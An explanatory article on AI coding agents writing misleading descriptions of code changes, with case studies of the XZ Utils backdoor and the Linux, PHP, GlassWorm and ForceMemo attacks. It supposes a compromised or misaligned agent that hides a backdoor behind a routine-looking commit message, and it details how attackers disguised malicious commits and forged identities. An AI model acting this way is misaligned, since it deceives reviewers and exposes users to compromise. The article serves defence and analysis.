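# Misleading descriptions of code changes by AI agents, and the safeguards against hidden malicious code

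## How a code change is described, reviewed and merged

Programmers change software a few lines at a time and attach a written explanation to each change: a title, a sentence on the reason, sometimes a page of notes. Other people read the explanation before deciding whether to accept the change. A person used to write both the code and the explanation, but now an AI coding agent, a system that edits code, runs tools and submits changes with little supervision, often writes both. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers on the code-hosting site GitHub have adopted such agents, distinguishes them from older code-completion tools by the size of the task and the degree of autonomy. An agent can go as far as starting from a bug report and submitting a complete change for review.

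An agent could add a backdoor to a project, giving someone secret access or control, and describe the change as routine maintenance. A busy reviewer might believe the description. How serious this problem is depends on who reads the description, when they read it, and what else they look at.

### From edit to release

In a harmless example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests in a program that handles dates. The agent corrects two test files. It also edits one line of the build file, which contains the instructions for turning source code into a finished program, so that the program uses a newer version of a date library. It saves all these changes under the message "Update tests".

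The saved change is a commit, and the message is its commit message. The diff shows the exact lines that the commit adds and removes. Here the diff covers three files, but the message describes only two. Developers who later search the project's history will see the message first, in a long list of similar one-line messages, and most will never open the diff.

The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for others to review, with a title and body describing it. The agent usually also gives a closing report to the developer who set the task. Here, "change description" means any text that explains a change, whether it is a commit message, pull request title and body, code comment, changelog entry or closing report. A description mismatch is a disagreement between that text and the diff, and "Update tests" is a mild example.

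Next, many projects have a server that automatically builds the code and runs the tests on every pull request, then shows a pass or a fail beside the description. Reviewers rely on this result, with some reason. But a pass means only that the code satisfied the tests, and in this example the agent has just rewritten two of them.

GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) divides the time before a merge into three intervals: from "ready for review" to the first review, from the first review to the final one, and from the final review to the merge. Reviewers comment, ask for changes or approve. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project, then merges the change into the main code. Many projects block the merge until a set number of reviewers have approved. Reviewers' comments add to the text about the change, and a maintainer with forty open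 requests may read only the title, the pass mark and a colleague's "looks good".

After the merge, a build machine produces the program, and the edited line in the build file takes effect. Test files normally stay in the repository (the project's store of code and history), but the newer date library goes out to users. A reader who trusted "Update tests" would therefore have wrongly concluded that nothing in the users' copy had changed.

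The changes in a release are described again in the changelog, which maintainers often assemble from the titles of merged pull requests. Administrators deciding whether to install the new version and distributors who package the program for others rely on the changelog, and few of them see the diff. The released file also does not always match the source that reviewers saw. In the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, a necessary part of the malicious code was only in the release archive. Provenance, a verifiable record of who made a piece of software, from which source and by which build process, lets users check that a release was built from the reviewed source, but it does not show that the source was benign.

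### What reviewers use the text for

A diff shows what changed but is a poor guide to why. Reviewers want to know the intent of a change, how far it reaches, and where to look first. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) collected eight elements that practitioners' guidelines recommend, looked for them in 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued the purpose of the change and an explanation of the code, because these preserve the reasoning for later readers. But a statement of the kind of feedback the author wanted best predicted that reviewers would engage with a pull request and accept it. This finding is a correlation, and because the pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, it concerns people writing for people. Still, it fits the idea that a description directs reviewers'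 attention as well as informing them, so an author who asks for comments on the tests will tend to get them.

Reviewers can manage without a description. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 34% of pull requests had none. In their own data, descriptions are more common on complex changes and in mature projects. Reading the whole diff also takes the most effort in those cases, and reviewers are presumably most tempted to trust the description.

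Reviewers may depend more on the description when an agent wrote the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, call the description the primary channel between agent and human reviewer, and argue that agents' pull requests are otherwise "largely black boxes". A reviewer can ask the agent why it changed the build file, but the answer will come from the same agent that wrote the description.

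None of this text is evidence about the code. Git, the program that records most projects' history, stores whatever message the author supplies without comparing it with the diff, so any message can accompany any change. Comments and descriptions have no effect on how the finished program runs. To learn what the code does, someone has to read it, run it or analyse it with a tool.

Reviewers can still check a description against the code. "Update tests" is easy to disprove because the list of changed files includes one that is not a test. Finding a mismatch within a single file, between what a function is said to do and what it does, requires understanding the code. Gong and colleagues offer reviewers three quick checks that don't require a close reading of the diff: whether the diff is empty, whether the description looks too short for the amount of code, and whether template phrases remain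 in it. These checks will catch sloppy work, but a false description that is fluent and long enough would pass all three.

### Three causes of a false description

Suppose a reviewer does notice the build file. Why did the agent leave it out of the message?

The inaccurate description was most likely an error, not an attempt to mislead. Language models make false statements about many things, including their own work. The agent may have summarised the task as the developer set it and left out a step it took along the way. Gong and colleagues rated 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests as highly inconsistent with their descriptions, but they did not measure the cause.

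The agent could also be compromised, meaning that an outsider is steering it without the knowledge of the developer who set the task. The outsider might have poisoned the model's training data, or hidden instructions in something the agent reads while it works, such as a bug report or a web page. The false description would then serve the outsider's purpose, and the agent might behave well on every task unrelated to that purpose.

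The agent could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In this case the aims came from training, so there would be no outsider's instructions to find.

All three histories can produce the same two-word message on the same three-file change. Writing style doesn't help to tell them apart, since a model writes equally smooth prose in each case. A follow-up question doesn't help either, since an agent that made a slip and an agent that was hiding something can both apologise and correct the message. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the text. A log of what the agent read may contain the planted instruction. Someone can also repeat the task with clean inputs and see whether the odd edit comes back. A single pull request will rarely provide enough evidence, but omissions that always favour the same result look less like accidents as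 they recur over many tasks.

The cause of a misleading description hardly affects the decision to merge, which depends on whether the diff is acceptable, but it matters a great deal afterwards. An honest error calls for a corrected message. If an outsider has compromised the agent, every change by agents that read the same poisoned source is suspect. If the model is misaligned, everything it has written is suspect, and so are its reviews of other agents' code.

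### How much code agents write, and who reviews it

That last possibility matters in practice because agents now write and review many code changes. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly account of activity on its platform, puts the agents' share of pull requests above 40% for September 2026, up from 17% in March. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), that share came to 110 million requests in the month, roughly six times the March number. GitHub counted every request that an agent first drafted, even if a person may have reworked it later. The figure measures activity rather than the quality of the code.

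Estimates of AI use are lower when researchers rely on visible traces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that 17% of merged pull requests in open-source AI research projects showed traceable AI use by the end of the study period. Traces are easy to lose. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) accepted a pull request as an agent's work only if its text or the submitting account carried a known signature, which excluded 38% of their candidates.

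How many of these changes does a person review? The published figures look contradictory:

- In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84.0% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or a review only by agents.
- In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, about 80% of pull requests without AI traces had a formal review by a person other than the author, and the rate for those with AI traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.
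- In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with agent pull requests merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and 13% did in February 2026.

Much of the conflict comes from what each study counts. The 84% figure counts every pull request equally, including those never merged, many of which needed no review. It also misses reviews in which a maintainer reads the diff but leaves no comment. The 8.1-point gap covers only merged changes and disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that a few very active accounts produce it. Accounts that submit pull requests in bulk by automation do stand out, with a human review rate below 30%. On this evidence, review of agents' work is patchy, probably improving, and weakest where volume is highest.

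AI reviewers, language models that comment on, approve or reject proposed changes, now do some of the reviewing. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, a post from early 2026, reports that the company's assistant, Copilot, does more than one in five code reviews on the site. Over 12,000 organisations had set it to run on every pull request.

AI tools now review some of the pull requests that AI agents write. Of the 2.83 million agent pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one identifiable AI review. The count is a lower bound, and the percentage applies only to agо requests that carried a known signature. Most of the data come from 2025, when the practice was growing very fast. In more than four-fifths of these AI-reviewed requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, though it may have used different underlying models,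 and a person may also have reviewed the code. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent.

An AI reviewer's comments leave the decision to merge with a person, but its approval may not. In January 2022 GitHub (2022) gave organisations a setting to stop its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise satisfy the required-approvals rule and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. In September 2026 GitHub began letting Copilot submit approvals that count toward this rule (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Organisation and repository administrators can turn it on, and repository administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Enterprise administrators can only keep it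 off everywhere or let each organisation decide. New commits cancel the approval. Copilot's reviews also now include an "approval assessment", an opinion on whether the change is ready, which does not count toward a merge. The announcement lists no exception for pull requests that Copilot's own agent wrote.

Anthropic has a similar feature in public beta. Claude Code Docs' *Claude Approvals* explains that a review by its model Claude can supply the approval where a GitHub rule requires one approval. It also states that if a project sets the number of people required to zero, a bot's pull request can merge without a person having looked at it. A rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the project makes a passing review a condition.

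### Evidence that bears on the risk

Nobody can count the backdoors that agents have hidden behind false descriptions, because successful ones go undetected, so the evidence has to be indirect. Past attacks by people show that maintainers have accepted malicious code with an innocent-looking record, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens or whether an agent could do as well. Contests in which programmers try to write innocent-looking malicious code test how well a skilled author can deceive a careful reader. In experiments with ordinary reviewers, researchers plant flaws and count how many of the reviewers find them, usually with less at stake than in real work.

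Counts of mismatches between descriptions and code in AI agents' pull requests give a background rate of error, but a deliberate falsehood would be hard to pick out among those errors. Sabotage evaluations test whether a model can, or will, secretly do harm while appearing to do its task, though the model may detect that it is being tested. An incident on a real project can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Researchers can isolate the effect of a description on an AI reviewer's verdict by showing the reviewer the same code under different descriptions.

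## The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. In early 2024 one of its two maintainers, known only by the name Jia Tan, put a backdoor into two releases. Jia Tan may be more than one person, as the project's list of authors, which FreeBSD distributes with its operating system, blames Jia Tan and "the team behind him". The project's history is public, so anyone can compare Jia Tan's description of each change with its purpose.

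The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not directly use liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils. But Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to report its status to the service manager systemd, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

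### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a first patch, which added a settings file for text editors. Jia Tan then sent more small patches, which Cox considers harmless even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of these in February 2022.

In April 2022 Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's work was not being merged, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. In May Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar complained again in June: "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project.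 Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of the month Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox reports that many of the email addresses in this campaign never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed the takeover from 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that the list had 29 earlier users and gained eight more during this phase, six of whom were active only then. They found no direct link between the other accounts and Jia Tan, so the case for a coordinated campaign rests on the pattern of activity.

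Jia Tan gradually gained authority over the project. In November 2022 Collin changed the address for bug reports to one that reached both of them, and by the end of December Jia Tan was merging commits directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. Jia Tan also began to build the release archives, the packaged files that distributions download. Cox dates this to version 5.4.2, but according to Collin's review notes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind XZ Utils, Jia Tan signed the tag for that version and Collin built its archives. Jia Tan then built the archives for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, which Collin has checked and found to contain nothing malicious.

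Most of Jia Tan's work in these years was ordinary. Przymus and Durieux sorted the changed lines by type and found more documentation and translation than code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently and dealt with users more than Collin did. By Przymus and Durieux's count, only eight commits were malicious, and the first of those came on 22 January 2024, more than two years after Jia Tan's first patch. In the Tukaani notes, Collin marks many commits "OK" and occasionally complains about an addition he never liked but accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting.

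In June 2023 someone called Hans Jansen sent patches that let the library choose the fastest version of a checksum routine when it starts. Collin reworked them and Jia Tan merged them. The speed gain was real but small, and the backdoor later depended on the feature. Cox found no other trace of Jansen online until March 2024, when the same name appeared in a request that Debian adopt the backdoored release. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were part of the plan, but describing them as an optimisation would have been accurate either way.

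Building a reputation like this by hand takes a long time. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan was already using automatic translation to produce some contributions, and they expect language models to make convincing ones easier to produce. A coding agent may not need such a reputation if a team gives it, on its first day, the access that Jia Tan took fourteen months to get.

### What Jia Tan wrote about the malicious changes

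Some of the cover for the backdoor came from a remark by Collin, who mentioned the dictionary size, a compression setting, to Jia Tan in January 2024. In the Tukaani notes, Collin writes that this gave "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". To someone reading the history later, the update would have looked like a contributor responding to feedback.

On 15 February Jia Tan added a build script to the list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. The commit message, "Update m4/.gitignore," presented this one-line change as routine upkeep. Jia Tan later altered the script to trigger the backdoor, and the added line helped make the script's absence from the repository look normal. Collin nevertheless judges the change correct in itself, because the usual build process creates a file of that name and the repository should not contain it.

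Most of the backdoor was added on 23 February in a commit with the message "Tests: Add a few test files." According to FreeBSD's copy of the project's commit log, the commit added five binary files, which the message presented as samples for testing decompression, and 19 lines to the text file that describes the test samples. Andres Freund later disclosed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that two of the binary files held most of the malicious code in disguised form, and remarked that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. According to Collin, however, the project's test script picks up every file in that directory, so each new file got at least a basic decompression test, which would make the commit message literally true.

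Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. Another change, whose commit is dated 26 February, altered the build's test for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. Jia Tan described it as "Build: Fix Linux Landlock feature test in Autotools and CMake builds" and wrote that the old test looked only for a header file, while the new one would also check for the system calls that Landlock needs. The change contained a stray full stop that made the check always fail in one of the project's two build systems, so the xz program lost its sandbox when built with that system. As sjw (2024) pointed out in the same thread, the person building it would get no warning unless they had explicitly demanded the sandbox.

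Velvindron (2024), also in that thread, put Jia Tan's message next to Collin's correction of 30 March, "CMake: Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check." Both messages begin with a claim to fix the same check. Collin recalls that he and others had discussed the need for the original fix, so the stated reason was genuine. The purpose of the sabotage is unclear. Cox notes that the sandbox protects the xz command, while the backdoor was in the library.

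Jia Tan wrote the next set of messages after tests in another project began to fail. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported to Fedora, in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*, that about 130 of the project's roughly 1,000 tests were failing. Those tests ran programs under Valgrind, a tool that watches for memory errors, and it was reporting errors in liblzma that the backdoor caused. On 5 March, Jia Tan committed two repairs to the checksum feature, which Cox and Collin both regard as fixes for a real bug. On 8 March, Jia Tan made another commit that claimed to fix the Valgrind errors. Cox describes this change as a misdirection that gave the errors an innocent explanation.

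The actual repair followed in a commit called "Tests: Update two test files", which replaced the two files carrying the malicious code with new versions that avoided the errors. Jia Tan claimed that the originals had come from random data on Jia Tan's own machine, and that "a constant seed was used to recreate these files" so that people could reproduce them in future. A seed is the starting value for a random-number generator, and the same seed in the same program always gives the same output.

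This explanation was false. Both the old and new files contained code that no random-number generator had produced, and the Valgrind errors were the real reason for replacing them. A reviewer could have tested the claim at the time by asking for the seed and the program, regenerating the files and comparing them. The explanation, as Cox quotes it, includes neither the seed nor the program, and a reviewer could have treated that as a reason to stop, since nobody could reproduce the files without them. But it read as if a conscientious developer were tidying up an earlier shortcut, and few people would demand proof of that.

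Collin's notes on the Tukaani site list three more titles from March as backdoor commits:

- "liblzma: Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c" claimed to correct slips in two source files. Collin does not say what it contributed, but Przymus and Durieux record that Jia Tan modified the checksum functions in the run-up to the second release.
- "Tests: Update RISC-V test files" claimed to refresh samples for a type of processor. Collin assigns it to the backdoor without explaining its part.
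- The third claimed to test whether xz could decompress one of the two files that carried the malicious code. Its likely use was to give that file an obvious reason to exist.

Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 on 9 March, with a false explanation of the Valgrind errors in the release notes. In a single entry, XZ Utils (2024) attributed two bugs to the checksum feature. One was real, and the other had supposedly caused liblzma to "falsely report an invalid write to Valgrind". Administrators and distributors who read only the notes therefore saw the false explanation alongside a true one.

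Comparing every commit message with its diff could have exposed only some of the deception. A careful reader could have found the stray full stop that contradicts the Landlock message. The Valgrind message gave the wrong cause for a fault, which takes some investigation to establish. "Add a few test files" matched its diff exactly, as did the message for the one-line change to the ignore list. Jia Tan deceived by omission in those two, so the comparison would not have flagged either.

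### Why review missed it

As a maintainer, Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone else's approval, though Collin still read some of them. Git lists Collin as the committer of the Landlock change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the full stop. Someone could have forged the committer entry, but Collin saw no signs of forged committers in his later review. After two years of patches that had mostly turned out fine, he had little reason to suspect this one was an attack.

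The Fedora bug shows more clearly how a false description misled people outside the project. Richard Jones, who was handling the problem for Fedora, had worked around it on 4 March by switching off the new checksum feature. On 9 March he wrote that Jia Tan's commit had fixed it, and the report was closed that day with the update to 5.6.1. After the disclosure another developer, Mark Wielaard, looked up the commit and wrote on Scott's bug page that it "does sound somewhat plausible". He doubted he would have found it suspicious, although he could see afterwards that the real fix had come an hour later in the test files. Both commits went into the same release, so testing that release could not show which one had fixed the bug, and better test results would have seemed to confirm the false explanation.

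The binary files were protected from scrutiny in a different way. A diff usually shows only a binary file's size, so the commit log shows the largest of the five test files growing from 0 to 35,430 bytes. Compression software needs damaged and odd-looking samples for testing, so strange contents were not a warning sign. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the description of the test directory explained that many of the files had been made by hand in a byte editor, and that no better "source code" for them existed. This explanation was true, and it gave reviewers a reason not to ask where such a file came from.

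The last piece of the backdoor was an altered build script that triggered it, which Jia Tan included in the release archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Release archives normally differ from the repository, because maintainers make them with tools that collect the source code and add generated files, so that others can build the program without installing those tools. Freund found that the alteration was absent both from the repository and from the "source code" downloads that GitHub apparently generates directly from it. Collin (2024) writes in *xz backdoor* that the malicious test files are harmless without this trigger. He decided to leave them in the project's history, since removing them would have meant dropping eight commits.

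The trigger was not committed to the repository, so there was no diff to check against a commit message. A perfect review of every change in the repository might have found the hidden code in the test files, but it would not have shown what activated that code. Finding the trigger required comparing the archive with the source.

Collin had made such a comparison once, after noticing before the official release of 5.4.5 that its archives contained wrong file permissions and ownership data. In the Tukaani notes, he recalls that the simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had used the wrong build command, but that Jia Tan would not admit to it. Collin built his own copy, compared the two, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 should have revealed the altered script. It would have been easy to discount, though, because earlier archives had shown harmless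 oddities, including an oversized file in 5.4.4 and a changelog whose last two commit identifiers did not match the repository's main 5.4 branch.

### The discovery, and what it leaves out

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft who had no role in XZ Utils, noticed that remote logins on a Debian development system were using a lot of processor time. A login attempt that used to fail in 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. He had also seen Valgrind errors. Freund traced the delay to liblzma and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package. He warned the distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

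Jia Tan's messages then became evidence about who was responsible. Freund considered whether an outsider had broken into an honest maintainer's account, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The false explanations had also continued for several weeks, each fitted to the latest problem, which made an error or a brief intrusion hard to believe.

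When the backdoor was disclosed, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Debian had added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. Red Hat confirmed that Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40 had included a backdoored release. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the discovery came weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux proper. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

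Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits and published clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure. Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that researchers at the security company Binarly found Debian images containing the backdoor still available for download in August 2025, and that Debian declined to remove them, regarding them as historical artefacts. Safeguards that projects have adopted since, such as building from the repository instead of the archive, address the trigger more directly than they address the misleading commit messages.

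Cox thinks a change to systemd would also have defeated the attack once distributions picked it up. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project merged the change on 5 March. Meanwhile, the attacker was improving the backdoor, and Freund found the code in 5.6.1 better disguised than in 5.6.0. He might have had no reason to look if the backdoor had run half a second faster.

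A performance fault exposed the XZ backdoor. Nobody had caught it by reading a commit message or a diff, and people went back to the messages afterwards, knowing what to look for. Because successful backdoors stay hidden, the known ones are probably clumsier or unluckier than average, so this case is a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed. Przymus and Durieux also warn about hindsight, since a hard-working newcomer who takes over dull jobs is usually not an attacker.

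The record shows that a maintainer and several distributions accepted malicious code whose history looked ordinary, and that one plausible message helped to close a bug report that might have exposed the backdoor. It does not show how much the wording mattered elsewhere, because Jia Tan could also merge changes, sign releases and point to two years of good work. People might have accepted the same test files with a vaguer message or none at all. Other attacks with harmless-looking change records differ in some of these conditions, though they too are known only because someone noticed them.

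## Other attacks that came with harmless-looking change records

Jia Tan spent two years earning permission to change XZ Utils. Other attackers have instead broken in or stolen a password, then put malicious changes straight into a repository under a name its developers already trusted. These cases can be compared by what the change record said, what the change did, who or what caught it, and how long that took.

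### A copy of the Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003 the master copy of the Linux kernel's source was in BitKeeper, a commercial program for recording changes. Some developers refused to use BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also exported the source to an older system called CVS. On 4 November someone edited a file directly in the CVS copy. The log credited the edit to "davem", the user name of the kernel developer David Miller, and the message was blank. About twenty minutes later, two more edits removed 58 lines and put 58 back. The second had the message "Oops, I worked on the the wrong file, fixed again."

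The change was two lines long. According to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, an expert reading it casually would have taken it for a check for an invalid request. But one missing character made the code replace the user's identity instead of testing it, so any program that made that request would have gained full control of the machine.

Princeton CITP credits the discovery to a missing approval record, since every genuine change carried a pointer to its entry in BitKeeper. The mailing-list thread gives a slightly different order of events. Larry McVoy (2003), who worked at BitMover, explained in *BK2CVS problem* that the company ran an automatic nightly job to compare checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, between its own copy and the public one. The job flagged the file, and McVoy then saw that the three newest log entries lacked the pointer. Miller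 denied making the edits. McVoy said the problem was corrected less than 24 hours after it occurred.

A program had detected the unauthorised change, but McVoy did not yet know what it was for and told the list that it was "not a big deal". Another developer asked to see the lines. Within half an hour of McVoy posting the diff, two readers had recognised a backdoor by reading the code. McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that."

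People soon disagreed about who deserved credit for catching the attack. In *One attempt thwarted*, posted on the news site LWN under the name lm (2003), McVoy rejected the idea that open source's many readers had caught it. He credited his company for training its engineers to be paranoid. Another commenter pointed out that the list's readers had identified the backdoor. Both accounts are accurate, but each covers only part of what happened.

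Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, wrote in the mailing-list thread that the change could not have reached an official release. He said he took changes only from BitKeeper or emailed patches, and would want an explanation for any patch to a core file. McVoy was less sure, because an honest developer working from the CVS copy might have submitted the two lines in a larger patch. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, worried about a patch emailed from a forged address, among other plausible changes, that claimed to fix a bug but opened a security hole. Researchers at the University of Minnesota later tried something similar.

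### A typo fix in PHP, 2021

PHP, a programming language, runs a large share of the world's websites. On 28 March 2021, its official repository received a commit in the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the language's creator. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) gives the commit message as "[skip-ci] Fix typo". Developers conventionally use the bracketed tag to skip a project's automated tests, which is reasonable for a typo.

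The commit added a backdoor that let anyone run code on an affected website by sending it a request with a particular word in one of the headers. Contributors found it by reading the code. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), Michael Voříšek asked what one of the lines did, and Jake Birchall accurately described the backdoor in reply. The maintainer Nikita Popov described this as routine post-commit review, and the developers removed the code at once.

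The attacker then restored the backdoor, this time in Nikita Popov's name. The second commit's title, reproduced in Popov's statement, described it as reverting the developers' revert of the "typo fix", though WeLiveSecurity describes the commit as claiming to revert the fix itself. The title was accurate about the revert, because the commit did restore what the developers had just removed, but the original description, "Fix typo", was still false. According to server logs, the second push came about twelve hours after the first, so the first backdoor lasted less than twelve hours. Neither backdoor reached a release.

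The names on the commits also misled the people responding to the attack. Nikita Popov first suspended Lerdorf's access, although Git lets anyone enter any author name, so the name did not show whose account the attacker had used. After the second commit, Popov found no entry for either push in the usual access log. He therefore wrote in the project's announcement that everything pointed to a break-in on the server itself (Popov, 2021). The project abandoned that theory nine days later, because the attacker had logged in with passwords through a second route that the log did not cover.

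PHP moved its development to GitHub and required two-factor login. In replies to the announcement, several developers called for signed commits, and Lerdorf agreed that the main repository could require them. A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a key can make, so signing would have exposed the use of other people's names. But a signature doesn't show whether a commit message is true, and Jia Tan could have signed every commit in XZ Utils.

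### GlassWorm, 2025 and 2026

GlassWorm is a criminal campaign that steals developers' passwords and access tokens and uses them to spread. In its best-known attacks, the malicious instructions are written in characters that are invisible in nearly all editors.

The security company Aikido learned of the campaign's move to GitHub in October 2025 from a developer who had noticed commits in his name across several of his repositories. In *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, Makari describes the commits as realistic feature updates, bug fixes and small cleanups in each project's usual style. Each ended with the same extra line. Git records the author of a change separately from the committer, who applied it. In these commits, the committer's email address was "null".

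A bigger wave of attacks followed in March 2026. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, searched GitHub for the extra line and found at least 151 affected repositories, which the attackers appeared to have altered between 3 and 9 March. The surrounding changes were again ordinary, such as documentation edits, new version numbers and minor fixes.

Justin Cappos, who studies software supply chains at New York University, told Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* that a person looking at such code "isn't going to spot anything". That is true of the hidden instructions, but the line that unpacks and runs them is visible, and Makari's October article points out that part of it stands out. A reviewer who compared a supposed version bump with its diff would have found a line unrelated to version numbers. However, the changes may not have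 had a reviewer, since a thief with the owner's credentials can often push a change without review.

### Did a language model write the cover?

Investigators of the GlassWorm attack observed that its harmless-looking changes fitted each project. The claim that a language model wrote these changes is an inference, which is stated more firmly in some reports than in others.

In October Makari called AI involvement possible. The March article offers two explanations, AI or the reuse of earlier commits, and adds that writing more than 151 tailored changes by hand would not have been feasible. Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* (2026), from another security company, argues from the same number that the attackers are "almost certainly using LLMs", and by the end it refers to "AI-generated cover commits" without qualification. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and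 VS Code* (2026) repeated Aikido's suspicion that language models were used but didn't mention the other explanation. None of these accounts cites direct evidence that a model was used.

*ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) documents a parallel wave in which the attackers wrote no new cover text for each project, although the argument from scale assumes that someone had to. Between 8 and 13 March, they used stolen credentials to alter more than 240 repositories of Python code. In each repository, they took the latest genuine commit, appended malware to one of its files, and overwrote the project's history with the result (a force-push). The altered commit kept its original message, author name and author date. The cover text was convincing because a real developer had written it about real work.

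The two waves probably had the same operator. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* found that the malware in both waves took its instructions from the same address on a public blockchain and used several of the same servers. At least one developer's account is on both Koi's and Sharma's lists of victims. The "null" email address from October also appears in many of the ForceMemo commits.

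This makes recycling at least as good an explanation for the March cover changes as the use of a language model, but I would not call it proof that they were recycled too.

An investigator could check whether a given documentation edit was already there before the attack, because GitHub's event log identifies the commit at the head of a project before and after each push. Sharma used this log to trace one of the replacements. Neither Aikido nor Koi reports making this check.

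A genuine message that has been reused is also harder to catch than an invented one, because it still matches nearly all of the diff and leaves only the appended code unexplained.

### Worms with stock messages

Other recent attackers put in much less effort. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a self-spreading program that changed five repositories of one maintainer within 49 seconds in 2026. All the commits used the message "chore: update dependencies [skip ci]" and the identity of GitHub's automation service, but they planted settings files for AI coding tools, with a hook that runs a script. The same message was enough for every commit because projects receive so many automatic dependency updates that few people look at them closely. Another worm, IronWorm, signed its commits as "claude" and gave them messages about lint warnings and missing tests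 to make them look like a coding agent's routine work.

The Shai-Hulud worm forged the names of trusted engineers on commits. The Record reports that GitHub displays an author's name and photo as if it had confirmed them, while the account that pushed the commit appears only in the event log, not on the commit's page. GitHub regards this as a property of Git and recommends signing commits, which the impersonated engineers had not turned on.

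### Which signals recur

| Case | What the record said | What the change did | What caught it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Blank message, David Miller's user name | Gave a program full control of the machine | Nightly checksum comparison, then readers of the diff | Under 24 hours |
| PHP, 2021 | "Fix typo", Lerdorf's name | Let outsiders run code on websites | Contributors reading the code after the commit | Under about 12 hours |
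| GlassWorm, October 2025 | Routine updates in the owner's name | Ran hidden malware | The owner noticed commits he had not made | Unknown |
| GlassWorm, March 2026 | Documentation edits, version bumps, small fixes | Ran hidden malware | Aikido, which already knew the extra line | Public 4 to 10 days after the changes |
| ForceMemo, March 2026 | The genuine message, author and date of an earlier commit | Downloaded and ran further malware | StepSecurity, Sharma's company | Public 6 days after the first changes |

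All five attacks used a false or borrowed identity. That identity gave the attack away when its real owner looked, or when the attacker was careless, as with the "null" address. Dates also helped expose the attacks. One ForceMemo commit had an author date in 2017 and a committer date in March 2026. But ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows that the committer's details are as easy to forge as the author's, so a more careful attacker would have made the dates match.

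Records that the attacker did not control were more dependable. BitMover had its own copy of the kernel source to compare against, and GitHub's event log still showed which commit ForceMemo had replaced.

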